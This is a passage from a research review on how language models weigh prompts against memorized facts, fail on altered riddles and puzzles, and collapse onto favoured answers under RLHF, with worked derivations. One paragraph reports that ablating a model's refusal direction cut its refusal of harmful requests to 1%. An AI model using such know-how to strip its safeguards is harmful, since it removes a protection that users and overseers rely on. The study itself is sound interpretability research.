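Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, looked for the mechanism a model uses to choose between the prompt and its memorized facts. Each of their prompts contains a false fact, an instruction either to ignore the context or to use only the context, and a question about the fact. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on this task and scored it by pair accuracy, which counts a question as correct only if the model answers correctly under both instructions.

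They then ran the model on two prompts that differed only in the instruction and copied internal activity from one run into the other. Copying the attention outputs of layers 12 to 16, out of 32, was enough to switch the answer. When this switched the model to the false answer given in the context, that answer became probable only after layer 24. The middle layers apparently record which source to use, and later layers retrieve the answer.

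To isolate this record, they trained a single direction u, a vector of length 1, in the model's internal state h after layer 16. The model's state has thousands of dimensions, and their intervention changes only one of them:

h′ = h − (u·h)u + cu

The second term removes the component of h along u, and the third replaces it with a chosen amount c. The researchers deleted the written instruction from the prompt and set c to 6 for context and −6 for memory. If the direction controls the choice between context and memory, changing c alone should switch the answer between London and Paris when the prompt calls London the capital of France.

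The direction worked in both tuned and base models, but the base model needed demonstrations. In the fine-tuned model, it gave a pair accuracy of 83%, compared with 95% for written instructions. It gave 73% in the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had no training on the task, far higher than written instructions achieved in that model. In the base model, it gave 0% with the bare question, but with ten demonstrations in the prompt, the base model scored higher than the fine-tuned one did under the same intervention. Minder and colleagues attribute the 0% to the base model's lack of instruction training. The score is weak evidence that the direction was missing, because pair accuracy requires two correct answers in a row and a base model may not answer questions at all.

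Similar directions also appeared in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. In all three families, a direction learned in a tuned model also worked in its base model, so post-training probably did not create the switch from scratch. The method worked better when the prompt stated the answer outright than when the model had to reason from the false fact, for example to compute a sum after the prompt had redefined one of the numbers.

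### What post-training does to stored facts

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared base and post-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They asked each model to judge whether paired statements were true, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". While the model processed the false statement, they replaced its internal state at one layer and one token with the corresponding state from the true statement. If the answer moved toward "TRUE", the state at that layer and token carried relevant knowledge. Repeating this for every layer and token produced a map of where the model uses the fact.

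Across seven sets of statements, the maps for base and post-trained Llama correlated between 0.98 and 0.998. Some of that agreement may come from the method and the task. Du and colleagues set the weaker effects to zero before comparing the maps, and the remaining effects cluster at the city, the country and the last token, which almost any model would need for this task. In their second, more informative test, states from the base model nearly always worked when inserted into the post-trained model, but the reverse often failed. Post-training evidently kept the old representations usable and added new ones.

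Refusal of harmful requests changed much more. The base Llama model refused 21% of them and the post-trained model refused 98%. Removing the post-trained model's own refusal direction cut its refusal rate to 1%, but removing the direction found in the base model only cut it to 95%. This fits poorly with the sharpening hypothesis, at least as an account of the model's internals, because the base model already refused sometimes but post-training made refusal depend on a largely different direction.

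Even if post-training leaves a memorized fact intact, it can change how often a model answers with that fact when the prompt contradicts it. Across six kinds of fact, Fouilhé and colleagues found that memorized answers were on average 12.7 percentage points less common in post-trained Qwen3 models than in their base versions. Memorized answers were 20.9 points more common in Ministral 3 Instruct, but 5 points less common in Ministral's reasoning versions. All the models received plain text without the chat format, which keeps the comparison equal but tests the post-trained models in an unfamiliar setting. Du and colleagues did not examine these model families, so we can only infer that post-training preserved the facts in them and changed only how readily the models use those facts. If so, the direction of the change depends on the training recipe.

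Teaching a model to use its prompt doesn't remove the competition between memorized facts and the prompt either. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) reports that instruction tuning raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on questions about accurate tables from 5% to 68%, but accuracy remained much lower on tables with altered values. When the altered values changed a model's answer, its written explanation often began to justify the new answer with real-world knowledge instead of the numbers in the table.

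### Two ways to find an answer, one way to choose

In the Llama experiments, Minder and colleagues found that different sets of layers bring in the memorized and in-context answers, though layer 24 takes part in both. The value along one direction determines which answer appears. These results suggest that retrieval of the two answers is partly separate, but selection between them happens in a shared step. The same step may also affect memorized phrases, since the direction that Lou and colleagues learned from factual conflicts carried over to Memo Trap.

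Forcing a direction to a value shows that it can control the answer, but not that the model ordinarily relies on it. Minder and colleagues have some evidence that the model does. Versions of the model whose values along the direction differed more between the two instructions also performed better on the task. The correlation was strong, at 0.91, but it comes from a small number of related models.

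Words in the prompt seem to become more likely as answers simply because they are there, so some of the prompt's influence may not involve a choice between the prompt and memorized facts. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that false context cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on factual questions from 79.4% to 22.4%, but accuracy also fell when the context was true, and even when it was the model's own earlier answer. The models in *MisleadQA* gave a wrong answer 29.3% of the time after a true sentence about a different year, place or person. Wang and colleagues found that the models still answered wrongly in about a fifth of the cases where, asked separately, they had judged that the sentence did not apply.

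The distinction between memory and context also differs from the one between pretraining and post-training. The memorized facts in these experiments almost certainly came from pretraining, so a shared step for choosing between memory and context is little evidence about habits that post-training creates. Minder and colleagues leave open whether their direction affects instruction-following more generally. One could test this by setting the direction toward the context in a model with a strong stylistic habit, forbidding the habit in the prompt, and counting how often it still appears.

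## Familiar riddles with the trick removed

In an old riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The solution is that his horse is called Sunday. If the riddle is changed so that he rides out on Monday, there is nothing to explain, but many chatbots still answer as if there were a trick.

Altered riddles test whether a model notices that a familiar question has changed. This is slightly different from what the prompts in the last two sections test, because the riddles contain no false statement and, unlike Memo Trap, don't state the expected answer.

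### Thirty riddles in two versions

In *The Riddle Riddle*, researchers at Princeton collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick, while keeping the structure and length. In one original, two fathers and two sons catch three fish and take one each, which works because they are a grandfather, a father and a son. In the altered version they catch four fish, so there are four people, and the original answer of three people would leave one fish over.

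Nine models answered each of the 60 items ten times. The prompt asked for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation. A tenth model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, marked the responses and agreed closely with a human coder on a sample of 240. The marking was generous. For example, a model was marked correct if it said that the horse was called Sunday and left on a Monday, because that also fits the altered story.

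The models got 84.9% of the original riddles right but 50.7% of the altered ones. In 90.8% of the errors on altered riddles, the answer relied on a trick where a literal reading was enough. The researchers also gave 100 people three riddles of each kind, with no time limit. The participants got 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered versions right.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because the researchers excluded trials in which a participant already knew the riddle, so the remaining participants had no memorized answer to suppress. Teaching people the original riddles before giving them the altered ones would make for a closer comparison. A few altered items also keep part of the trick. One original follows a sentence about a railroad crossing with a request to spell "that" without any R's. The altered version rules out T's instead, and its answer key still takes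 "that" to mean the word itself.

The models proposed a trick on 49.7% of altered riddles, while people who read the same questions did so on only 11.6%. The odd phrasing therefore can't be the whole explanation, although asking "How is this possible?" about a cowboy who stays one night and leaves the next day might make a reasonable reader suspect a trick.

### Completing a riddle from its opening words

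The researchers then tested whether the models had memorized the original riddles. They gave each model the first 40% of a riddle's words and told it to continue the text word for word. For the cowboy riddle, the model was given eight words, "A cowboy rode into town on Sunday, he", and had to produce the other 12. The researchers chose 40% because, in a pilot, the first 20% was often too short to identify the riddle, and after 60% much of the remainder was a stock question that a model could guess.

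They scored each continuation with ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap based on the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with or without other words in between. If that series has L words, the continuation has m and the true remainder has n, the score is

ROUGE-L = 2L / (m + n)

A score of 1 means exact reproduction, and 0.8 or more counted as near-verbatim. Suppose a model continued the cowboy riddle with "stayed three days and rode out on Sunday. How is that possible?" Nine words match in order, so the score is 18/24, or 0.75, which is too low to count as near-verbatim even though the model has clearly memorized a version of the riddle. Riddles circulate in many wordings, so the test probably misses some that the models have memorized.

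Even so, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each completed 43% of the riddles near-verbatim. All nine models could do this for a riddle about an echo that speaks without a mouth, but there were others that none could complete.

Finally, the researchers compared recall with accuracy, using a regression that accounted for differences in riddle difficulty and model ability. They report the results as odds ratios. The odds of success are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, so an 80% chance means odds of 4. Each odds ratio here is the factor by which an increase of one standard deviation in the ROUGE-L score multiplies those odds.

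For original riddles, the odds ratio was 1.43 (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 1.84), which would raise a 50% chance of success to about 59%. For altered riddles, it was 0.76 (0.64 to 0.90), which would lower a 50% chance to about 43%.

Models did better on the original riddle and worse on the altered version when they could recall the original, as one would expect if they were retrieving a stored answer. These opposite effects are the strongest part of the evidence, because recall should predict success on both versions if it were only a sign of a capable model or an easy riddle. But the effect is modest compared with the 34-point gap between the two versions. Either the recall test is a rough measure of what the models have memorized, or they also answer as if there were a trick in riddles they haven't memorized.

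### The same logic in unfamiliar words

If a model makes the error because it has memorized a puzzle, it should do better when the same easy question no longer resembles that puzzle. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* with 97 well-known puzzles that they had edited to make the answers obvious.

One original puzzle has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour, and the question is whether all the chameleons can end up the same colour. They can't, because each meeting changes the difference between the numbers of any two colours by 0 or 3. For one colour to remain, the other two must both reach zero, so their starting numbers would have to differ by a multiple of 3, and no two of these numbers do. The easy version starts with 15 purple and 15 yellow,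 which can pair off and all turn maroon.

Every model did worse on the easy versions. GPT-4o fell from 75.3% on the originals to 19.6%, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 fell from 87.6% to 74.2%. OpenAI's o1 got 39 of the 97 easy puzzles wrong. Human annotators found that 22 of those 39 solutions were almost the same as the solution to the original puzzle, and another ten contained other material from the original. Some correct answers had the same problem. On the easy chameleon puzzle, o1 checked the multiple-of-3 condition, found that it no longer ruled anything out, and answered yes without noticing that the purple and yellow chameleons could pair off.

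The researchers then rewrote 64 of the easy puzzles in new settings. The chameleons became fans of three football clubs, two of which had 31 fans each. All nine models did better on the rewritten questions, by 5 to 19 percentage points. Five points is only about three questions out of 64, so the smallest gains could be chance. Two of the tested models had also drafted the new wording, which may have made it easier to follow. Still, the improvement across all nine models is good evidence that resemblance to a famous puzzle in itself hurts performance.

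The new wording only partly solved the problem. In this subset, o1 scored 77% on the original puzzles, 50% on the easy versions and 59% on the rewritten ones. Memorization partly explains the high score on the originals, so the score on the rewritten puzzles would not necessarily be as high. But the remaining errors suggest that the model either still recognized the puzzle in its new setting or looked for difficulty in any question that sounded like a puzzle.

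### Reasoning that changes the question

Some models write down the altered condition and then discard it. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of Fibonacci's rabbit problem in which the first pair of rabbits is permanently infertile, so the number of rabbits never changes. A reasoning model dismissed this interpretation as trivial, decided that the rabbits were only temporarily infertile, and calculated the usual Fibonacci sequence. When another prompt stated that the question was not a Tower of Hanoi problem (a puzzle about moving discs between pegs), the model treated the statement as a typo.

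*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025), a test with 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles, includes a similar case. Three ants stand at the corners of a triangle, and all "randomly pick the clockwise direction". The probability of a collision is 0, because ants walking the same way round never meet. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic answered 3/4, which is correct for the usual puzzle, where each ant picks either direction at random. One response stated that it was interpreting the phrase as "randomly pick a direction". That guess is defensible, because nobody can randomly pick the only option. The change to the rabbits is much harder to defend, since "permanently infertile" has only one sensible meaning.

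Jang and colleagues compared reasoning models with assistants that answer without long reasoning. They call the assistants "base" models, but all of them had post-training. The test has 80 altered puzzle questions, built from ten puzzles, and 84 altered mathematics problems. The plain accuracies on the puzzles were as follows.

| Model without / with long reasoning | Without | With |
|---|---|---|
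| Qwen3-32B, same model | 67.7% | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-235B, same model | 64.5% | 38.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, same model | 73.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, same model | 65.9% | 65.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 / DeepSeek R1 | 54.0% | 50.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B / QwQ-32B | 30.2% | 38.4% |

Jang and colleagues emphasize another score, p-pass@1, which leaves out attempts where the model seems to have missed the altered condition. A judge model reads the first 15 paragraphs of the reasoning and sets pₖ to 1 if they reflect the condition and to 0 if they don't. With cₖ equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the score is

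p-pass@1 = Σ cₖpₖ / Σ pₖ

The p-pass@1 score is meant to separate misreading from stubbornness, but it counts only attempts that pass the judge's test, so it compares models on different sets of attempts. Qwen2.5-32B passed the test in 73% of attempts and QwQ-32B in 98%. QwQ answered more of the questions correctly but scored slightly lower on p-pass@1, at 39.1% against 40.9%, so plain accuracy is the safer comparison.

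In the first four rows, the same model answered with its reasoning switched on and off. Its training was identical, so the large drops in Qwen3 and Claude must come from how the model produced its answer. Jang and colleagues found one sign of how this happens when they compared each paragraph of reasoning with the solutions to the original and altered problems. In attempts that ended in a wrong answer, the reasoning grew more like the original solution as it went on.

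To examine the effect of training, the study tested five models that other groups had produced from Qwen2.5-7B with various kinds of reinforcement learning. All five scored below the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on altered problems from the AIME, an American mathematics contest. On altered problems from MATH500, another collection, two scored slightly above the instruction-tuned model.

The mathematics results deserve little weight because the answer key has mistakes. Three of the six altered problems that Jang and colleagues print as samples have faulty reference answers. One answer includes x = −1 as a solution to an equation whose denominator is zero at that value. Another gives 1/36 as the minimum of a fraction that can equal 1/84. The third gives a minimum for a quantity that has none. With errors like these, a model could be marked wrong for reasoning carefully.

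Other studies seem to show that reasoning helps, but they mostly compare different models. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues report 59.7% for o3 and 29.5% for GPT-4o, and 54.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 46.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The better model in each pair was newer and also the one that reasoned. Malek and colleagues also conclude that reasoning models do better on easy puzzles, but in their most closely matched pair, the reasoning version did worse. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 53% on the 64-question subset, and its reasoning version scored 36%. The reasoning version was also 22 points worse on the rewritten puzzles, so it had trouble with easy questions in general.

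### Prompts that ask for careful reading

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues tried to prevent these errors with a structured prompt. They told the model to read the problem twice, identify the question, list the given information, solve the problem step by step, and check the answer against the original question. They also told it not to use outside knowledge or memorized solutions, or to assume anything the problem didn't state.

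The five open-weight models had already received a request to reason step by step, so the gains come on top of that.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Structured prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 49.7% | 56.4% |
| Phi 4 | 32.2% | 38.3% |
| Llama 3.1 | 30.9% | 35.6% |
| InternLM | 26.8% | 36.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.1% | 27.5% |

The proprietary models improved by about 10%. These gains may slightly overstate the prompt's benefit, because the researchers revised it repeatedly after trying it on benchmark problems. They report that the steps and the prohibitions worked better together than separately. Four of the five open-weight models still failed on more than 60% of the altered puzzles when the prompt explicitly banned memorized solutions.

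Jang and colleagues tried shorter hints on Qwen3-32B, such as telling it that the problem contained no typographical errors and that it should follow the instructions as written. Depending on the hint, accuracy on the altered AIME problems rose from 29.6% to between 36.0% and 42.7%, while accuracy on the original problems changed little. Stopping the reasoning after 2,000 tokens raised accuracy on the altered problems further, to 51.5%, but cut accuracy on the original problems from 72.8% to 28.7%. The faulty answer key also affects these scores on the altered problems, though the same key was used for every prompt.

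A user who knows that a puzzle has changed can easily add one of these hints. But someone who changes a condition by accident, or whose everyday problem happens to resemble a puzzle, has no reason to add one.

### A stored answer or a habit of finding puzzles

The recall test and the rewritten puzzles both show that familiarity with the originals contributes to the errors. Most of that familiarity probably comes from pretraining, since the riddles and their solutions are common on the web. The evidence for this is weaker than it was for proverbs, where researchers saw accuracy fall during the pretraining of the Pythia models. None of the studies of altered puzzles described here compares a base model with its tuned version. Riddles and mathematics problems are also well suited to post-training, so a model could have been trained on the same puzzle in both stages.

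Post-training might also create a more general habit of treating odd questions as puzzles. If the example riddles in supervised fine-tuning always have a clever answer, a model would learn to give clever answers to anything phrased like a riddle, including riddles it has never seen. RLVR could have a similar effect in mathematics. The problems it uses seldom include a condition that makes them trivial, so a model that treated strange conditions as misprints would rarely lose reward. Claude Opus 4.5 has read a distressed message as a riddle, although there was no original riddle for it to recall.

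The two explanations predict different mistakes. A model that relies on a stored answer should give the original one, such as the grandfather, father and son, while a model with a general habit should also invent new tricks. *The Riddle Riddle* counts both kinds of mistake as inventive reasoning, so the 90.8% figure doesn't distinguish them. The results from Malek and colleagues are more useful here, because o1's 22 near-copies clearly came from the original puzzles. Stored solutions therefore account for more than half of the errors, at least for o1.

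A better test would give Olmo 3 the altered riddles, in both familiar and unfamiliar wording, after each of its training stages. If pretraining caused the errors, the base model should already do worse on the familiar wording than on the unfamiliar wording. If post-training added a habit of treating questions as puzzles, errors on the unfamiliar versions should become more common after fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Any solved examples in the base model's prompt would have to mix real riddles with literal questions to avoid suggesting either approach.

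Having stored answers doesn't determine how a model behaves, wherever those answers came from. *The Riddle Riddle* found large differences in behavior between models with similar recall.

| Model | Completed near-verbatim | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 73.5% | 50.7% |
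| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 89.3% | 46.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 78.0% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |

Excluding Gemini 3.1 Pro, the three models that completed the fewest riddles did best on the altered versions, and Claude Opus 4.6, which completed the most, did worst. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed as many as Opus but scored 51 points higher on the altered versions.

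Reasoning may be part of the explanation. The researchers state that no model used extended reasoning, but they left every model except Qwen on its default settings. According to Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide*, Gemini 3.1 Pro reasons at the "high" level by default and has no "minimal" setting, so it almost certainly reasoned before answering. Reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 47.0%, and Google's documentation page *Gemini thinking* says that its reasoning can't be switched off. Both models automatically adjust how much they reason, and the older one may have reasoned very little on questions that looked familiar.

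Google may also have trained the newer model on altered puzzles. Malek and several of his colleagues work at Google DeepMind, and their puzzle set has been public since 2025. Running Gemini 3.1 Pro at its "low" setting and Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning on would show how much of the 51 points comes from reasoning.

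## Mode collapse in GPT-3 models and the mathematics of preference training

Mode collapse is the concentration of a model's outputs on a few answers where many would be acceptable. For example, a model asked for a random number may nearly always give the same one, even though no single answer stands out in the training text. Proverbs, facts and famous riddles do each have one answer that stands out, so a model that overuses it is probably repeating something from pretraining. When people first described mode collapse in chat-style models, they blamed post-training, and RLHF in particular.

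### The favourite number of text-davinci-002

In November 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus published *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a collection of observations about text-davinci-002, an instruction-following model in OpenAI's GPT-3 family. Whenever janus asked it "Are bugs real?", it replied in almost the same words that there was no one answer. The temperature was 1, a setting at which the software samples each token with the probability the model assigns. The sameness therefore came from the model, which often gave a single token more than 99% probability. An older base model, davinci, gave varied replies.

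When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, text-davinci-002 was most likely to answer 97. With other wordings of the prompt, its most likely answer was usually 97, 33 or 42, with a probability from 10% to 70%. The base model spread its probability fairly evenly across the numbers, though 42 was slightly more likely than the rest.

At first janus suspected that the training data contained many even-handed answers to controversial questions, and that a question about bugs looked controversial enough to trigger one. But that wouldn't explain the model's preference for 97, which nobody would have trained it to have. Also, when janus rewrote part of a reply about bugs and let the model continue, the model usually returned to the same conclusion, once word for word.

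The post originally attributed all this to RLHF, but several sources then told janus that text-davinci-002 had not been trained with RLHF. OpenAI had fine-tuned it on samples that human raters liked, using the FeedME method that also appeared in the Memo Trap contest. In a correction, janus apologised for spreading the error but did not retract the observations.

The correction removes reinforcement learning from the explanation, but not human preference. Suppose raters approve answer y with probability s(y), and the developers fine-tune only on approved samples. The model learns a distribution proportional to p(y)s(y), where p(y) is the probability of y under whatever model wrote the samples. One round of this has a mild effect. If raters approve one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, an even split between them becomes 60:40. A preference as strong as the one for the number 97 would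 take much more lopsided approval, or samples from a model that had already collapsed.

In March 2023 other researchers repeated the random-number test on text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF, and found that the preference for 97 was gone. They also compared the entropy of both tuned models, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability, with that of their actual base model, code-davinci-002. The base model did not consistently have the highest entropy across four prompts, and it had the lowest on a fifth. They concluded that fine-tuning had caused text-davinci-002 to collapse on some prompts, but they found no evidence that RLHF had a special effect.

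Four prompts is a small sample, and two of them imitated a programming session, a format in which janus had already got fairly even numbers out of text-davinci-002. The measure also covers only the next token, so it can miss stories that vary at every word but always end in the same place. One of janus's examples is an anecdote from the researcher Paul Christiano about an OpenAI model that was trained to produce positive sentiment and steered every story it was given towards a wedding party. Its next-token entropy might have looked quite ordinary.

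*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* measured the two separately and found that supervised and reward-based fine-tuning affect them differently. Both sides of the dispute could therefore have been right about what they measured.

### The same model before and after RLHF

Outsiders could only guess at how OpenAI had trained its models. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, avoided the problem by training their own. They fine-tuned Meta's base model LLaMA 7B on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries. They then fitted a reward model to about 64,000 human comparisons of summaries and ran RLHF with β = 0.05.

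For each of 500 posts, they sampled 16 summaries at temperature 1. One measure is the number of distinct word sequences in the 16 summaries, adjusted for length. Another is 1 minus the average similarity between vectors that represent the summaries' meanings. They also applied both measures to a set containing one summary from each post, to see whether the model wrote similar summaries for different posts.

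RLHF sharply reduced the variety among summaries of the same post. Kirk and colleagues give exact numbers for a second set of models, based on Meta's OPT. These are the results for the largest of those models, which has 6.7 billion parameters.

| What the score compares | After SFT | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Wording, summaries of one post | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| Meaning, summaries of one post | 0.45 | 0.06 |
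| Wording, summaries of different posts | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Meaning, summaries of different posts | 0.73 | 0.73 |

This model wrote nearly the same summary each time it was given the same post, but its summaries of different posts varied as much as before. In the smallest OPT model, RLHF also made summaries of different posts more alike, and the score for variety in wording fell from 0.86 to 0.69. LLaMA showed a small drop of the same kind. Kirk and colleagues regard this as the first rigorous evidence that RLHF can pull a model towards one style whatever the input. The wedding parties would be an extreme case of this, while a favourite random number is closer to the first two rows.

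They also tried using the reward model without reinforcement learning, by sampling 16 summaries from the SFT model and keeping the one with the highest reward. Summaries of different posts stayed about as varied as they were after SFT, so the reward model alone did not narrow the output. But this selection is mild, because it can make a summary at most 16 times as likely as it was before, while RLHF has no such limit.

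The experiment supports janus's original suspicion better than janus's own example did, at least for short summaries. The result doesn't extend easily to chatbots. In initial tests on instruction-following models, Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful differences in diversity, possibly because their measures suit outputs of about a sentence. They also compared RLHF with SFT and not with the base model, so their numbers don't measure any variety lost during SFT.

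### Where preference training is heading

The objective of RLHF explains why it could have so strong an effect. Take one prompt, and let p₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives answer y. Usually the starting model is the SFT model. Let π(y) be the probability after training and r(y) the reward. RLHF looks for the π that maximizes

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / p₀(y))

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence from the starting model, written KL(π‖p₀), which is zero if the model hasn't changed and grows as it moves away. To find the best π, define a new distribution

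q(y) = p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for the reward gives r(y) = β ln(q(y)/p₀(y)) + β ln Z. Put that into J, and the terms in p₀ cancel:

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖q)

Z doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so J is largest when KL(π‖q) is zero, which happens only if π equals q. The ideal result of RLHF is therefore the starting model's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), then rescaled. DPO has the same optimum. The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) develops this interpretation.

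To put numbers in, we need to get from preferences to rewards. Reward models normally assume that raters prefer A to B with probability

e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the reward gap equals the logarithm of the odds. If raters prefer A 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 and the gap is ln 1.5, about 0.41. Training then multiplies the odds of A over B by exp(0.41/β), or 1.5^(1/β). At β = 0.1, that is 1.5¹⁰, about 58.

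If the two answers were equally likely at first, the model ends up giving A about 98% of the time, even though raters preferred it only 60 to 40. The table shows the final share of A for other starting points, assuming that A and B are the only possible answers.

| Share of A before training | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 98.3% | 99.97% |
| 10% | 14.3% | 86.5% | 99.7% |
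| 1% | 1.5% | 36.8% | 97.1% |

According to Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1. In their example, a preference of 80 to 20 becomes 99.9999% at β = 0.1. They add that a model could end up nearly always using the same one of two synonyms even if the rater hardly cares which it uses. Whether this happens depends on β and on how slight the preference is, and an exact tie has no effect. If the model starts out equally likely to use either word, a preference of 51 to 49 becomes only about 60 to 40 at β = 0.1, but 98 to 2 at β = 0.01.

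The value of β means little without the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. The percentages in the table hold only if the rewards are on the Bradley–Terry scale.

Setting β to 1 would avoid the exaggeration, but in the first column a model that starts at 10% for A ends at only 14%, even though raters prefer A. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that this happens even if the reward model represents the raters perfectly. RLHF reproduces the raters' preferences exactly only when β is 1 and the starting model gives both answers the same probability. The paper uses the term preference collapse for the extreme case, in which the trained model no longer reflects the minority preference at all. If the starting model gives one answer almost no probability, the raters' preferences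 have little effect at β = 1.

Such lopsided starting points are common. Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B and found that one was usually far more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more balanced. Length may be part of the reason. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a long answer is nearly always less probable than a short one, even if its content is ordinary. A lopsided start therefore doesn't always mean that pretraining favoured the content of the more probable answer.

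Collapse onto the majority's choice can be useful. If four raters in ten pick the wrong sum by mistake, a developer wants the model to give the right one every time. Slocum and colleagues concede that some exaggeration can filter out random error, and trained raters disagree a lot, at a rate of 37% in the preference data they used. But the formula treats careless mistakes and real differences of taste the same way.

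As a remedy, they split the KL penalty into two separately weighted parts, one that keeps the model close to its starting point and one that rewards variety. After ordinary DPO training, Mistral-7B-Instruct kept naming the doctor in its two-sentence stories Amelia. With twice the weight on variety, the names and the doctors' relatives varied more. This is good evidence that the penalty term contributes to the habit.

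### When raters prefer familiar text

In the examples so far, raters judge A and B on their merits. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that they also like text for being familiar. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have often met and to trust what they can read easily. If raters of chatbot answers do the same, the reward partly measures how typical an answer is. Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias, and they write the reward as

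r(y) = u(y) + α ln p₀(y)

Here u(y) is how useful the answer really is, and α is the strength of the bias. As a stand-in for familiarity they use the probability that a base model gives the answer, since a base model has learned what text is common. With this reward, the optimum becomes

π(y) ∝ p₀(y)^γ exp(u(y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

The bias raises the base model's probabilities to a power greater than 1, which shifts probability from unlikely answers to likely ones. Suppose two jokes are equally good, and the base model produces them 60% and 40% of the time. With α = 0.4 and β = 0.1, the power is 5. The odds go from 1.5 to 1.5⁵, about 7.6, and the split becomes 88 to 12. This happens even if no rater thinks the first joke is better, because the bias favors the more familiar joke and a small β amplifies that preference.

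*Verbalized Sampling* tests for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and, separately, for overall helpfulness. The researchers formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating. In these pairs, the answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 with GLM 4.5 Base. An advantage of one standard deviation in typicality multiplied an answer's odds of being rated more helpful by about 1.4 or 1.5. When the researchers used all 28,283 pairs and controlled for correctness statistically, the estimates of α were slightly lower, at 0.46 and 0.49.

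A broader check used five base models and four preference datasets. In every combination, the base model gave the preferred answer the higher probability more than half the time (51.6% to 61.7%). This is weaker evidence of a bias, because good answers may be more probable anyway. GPT-4 also supplied the judgements in one of the datasets, so those judgements are not direct evidence about human psychology. The matched pairs are also inconclusive, because two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear writing may be both more helpful and more predictable.

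The size of the effect is harder to establish than its existence. The formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, but the researchers estimated α from the average log-probability per token. For answers of n tokens, their estimate therefore implies a power of 1 + α/(nβ). With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the power is 6.7 for one-token answers but about 1.06 for 100-token answers. The latter would turn a 60:40 split into 61:39. HelpSteer contains full-length answers, so the measurement supports only a slight sharpening for answers of that length. A power of 5 might be realistic for one-word answers, but this experiment didn't test them.

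Reward models may also favor familiar text independently of the raters' preferences. Developers usually build reward models from pretrained language models, as Kirk and colleagues did. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compared the scores that ten reward models give to single words with how common the words are in English. On a prompt about the "best" thing, all ten scored common words higher. Seven did so even on a prompt about the "worst" thing, which has little to do with usefulness. The paper suggests that word frequencies from pretraining influence the reward.

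Reward models may inherit preferences for particular words from pretraining. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) lists the highest-scoring tokens in reward models built on different base models. By the end of training, these included "Wonder" and "Possibility" for Gemma-based models and "LOVE" and "LIFE" for Llama-based ones. If a reward model's preferences come from its own pretraining, a habit that first appears during RLHF may still come partly from pretraining, possibly that of a different model.

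### What each stage contributes to a habit

The formula for the optimum also shows how to divide a habit between the stages. For two answers, take the logarithm of the odds:

ln(π(A)/π(B)) = γ ln(p₀(A)/p₀(B)) + (u(A) − u(B))/β

The first term comes from the starting model, magnified by any typicality bias, and the second from real preference. If A starts at 10% and raters prefer it 60 to 40, with β = 0.1 and no bias, the starting model contributes −2.2 and preference +4.1. The sum is about +1.9, which gives the 86.5% in the table. A strong typicality bias, with a power of 5, would lower the first term to −11 and leave A at 0.1%, although it is the better answer.

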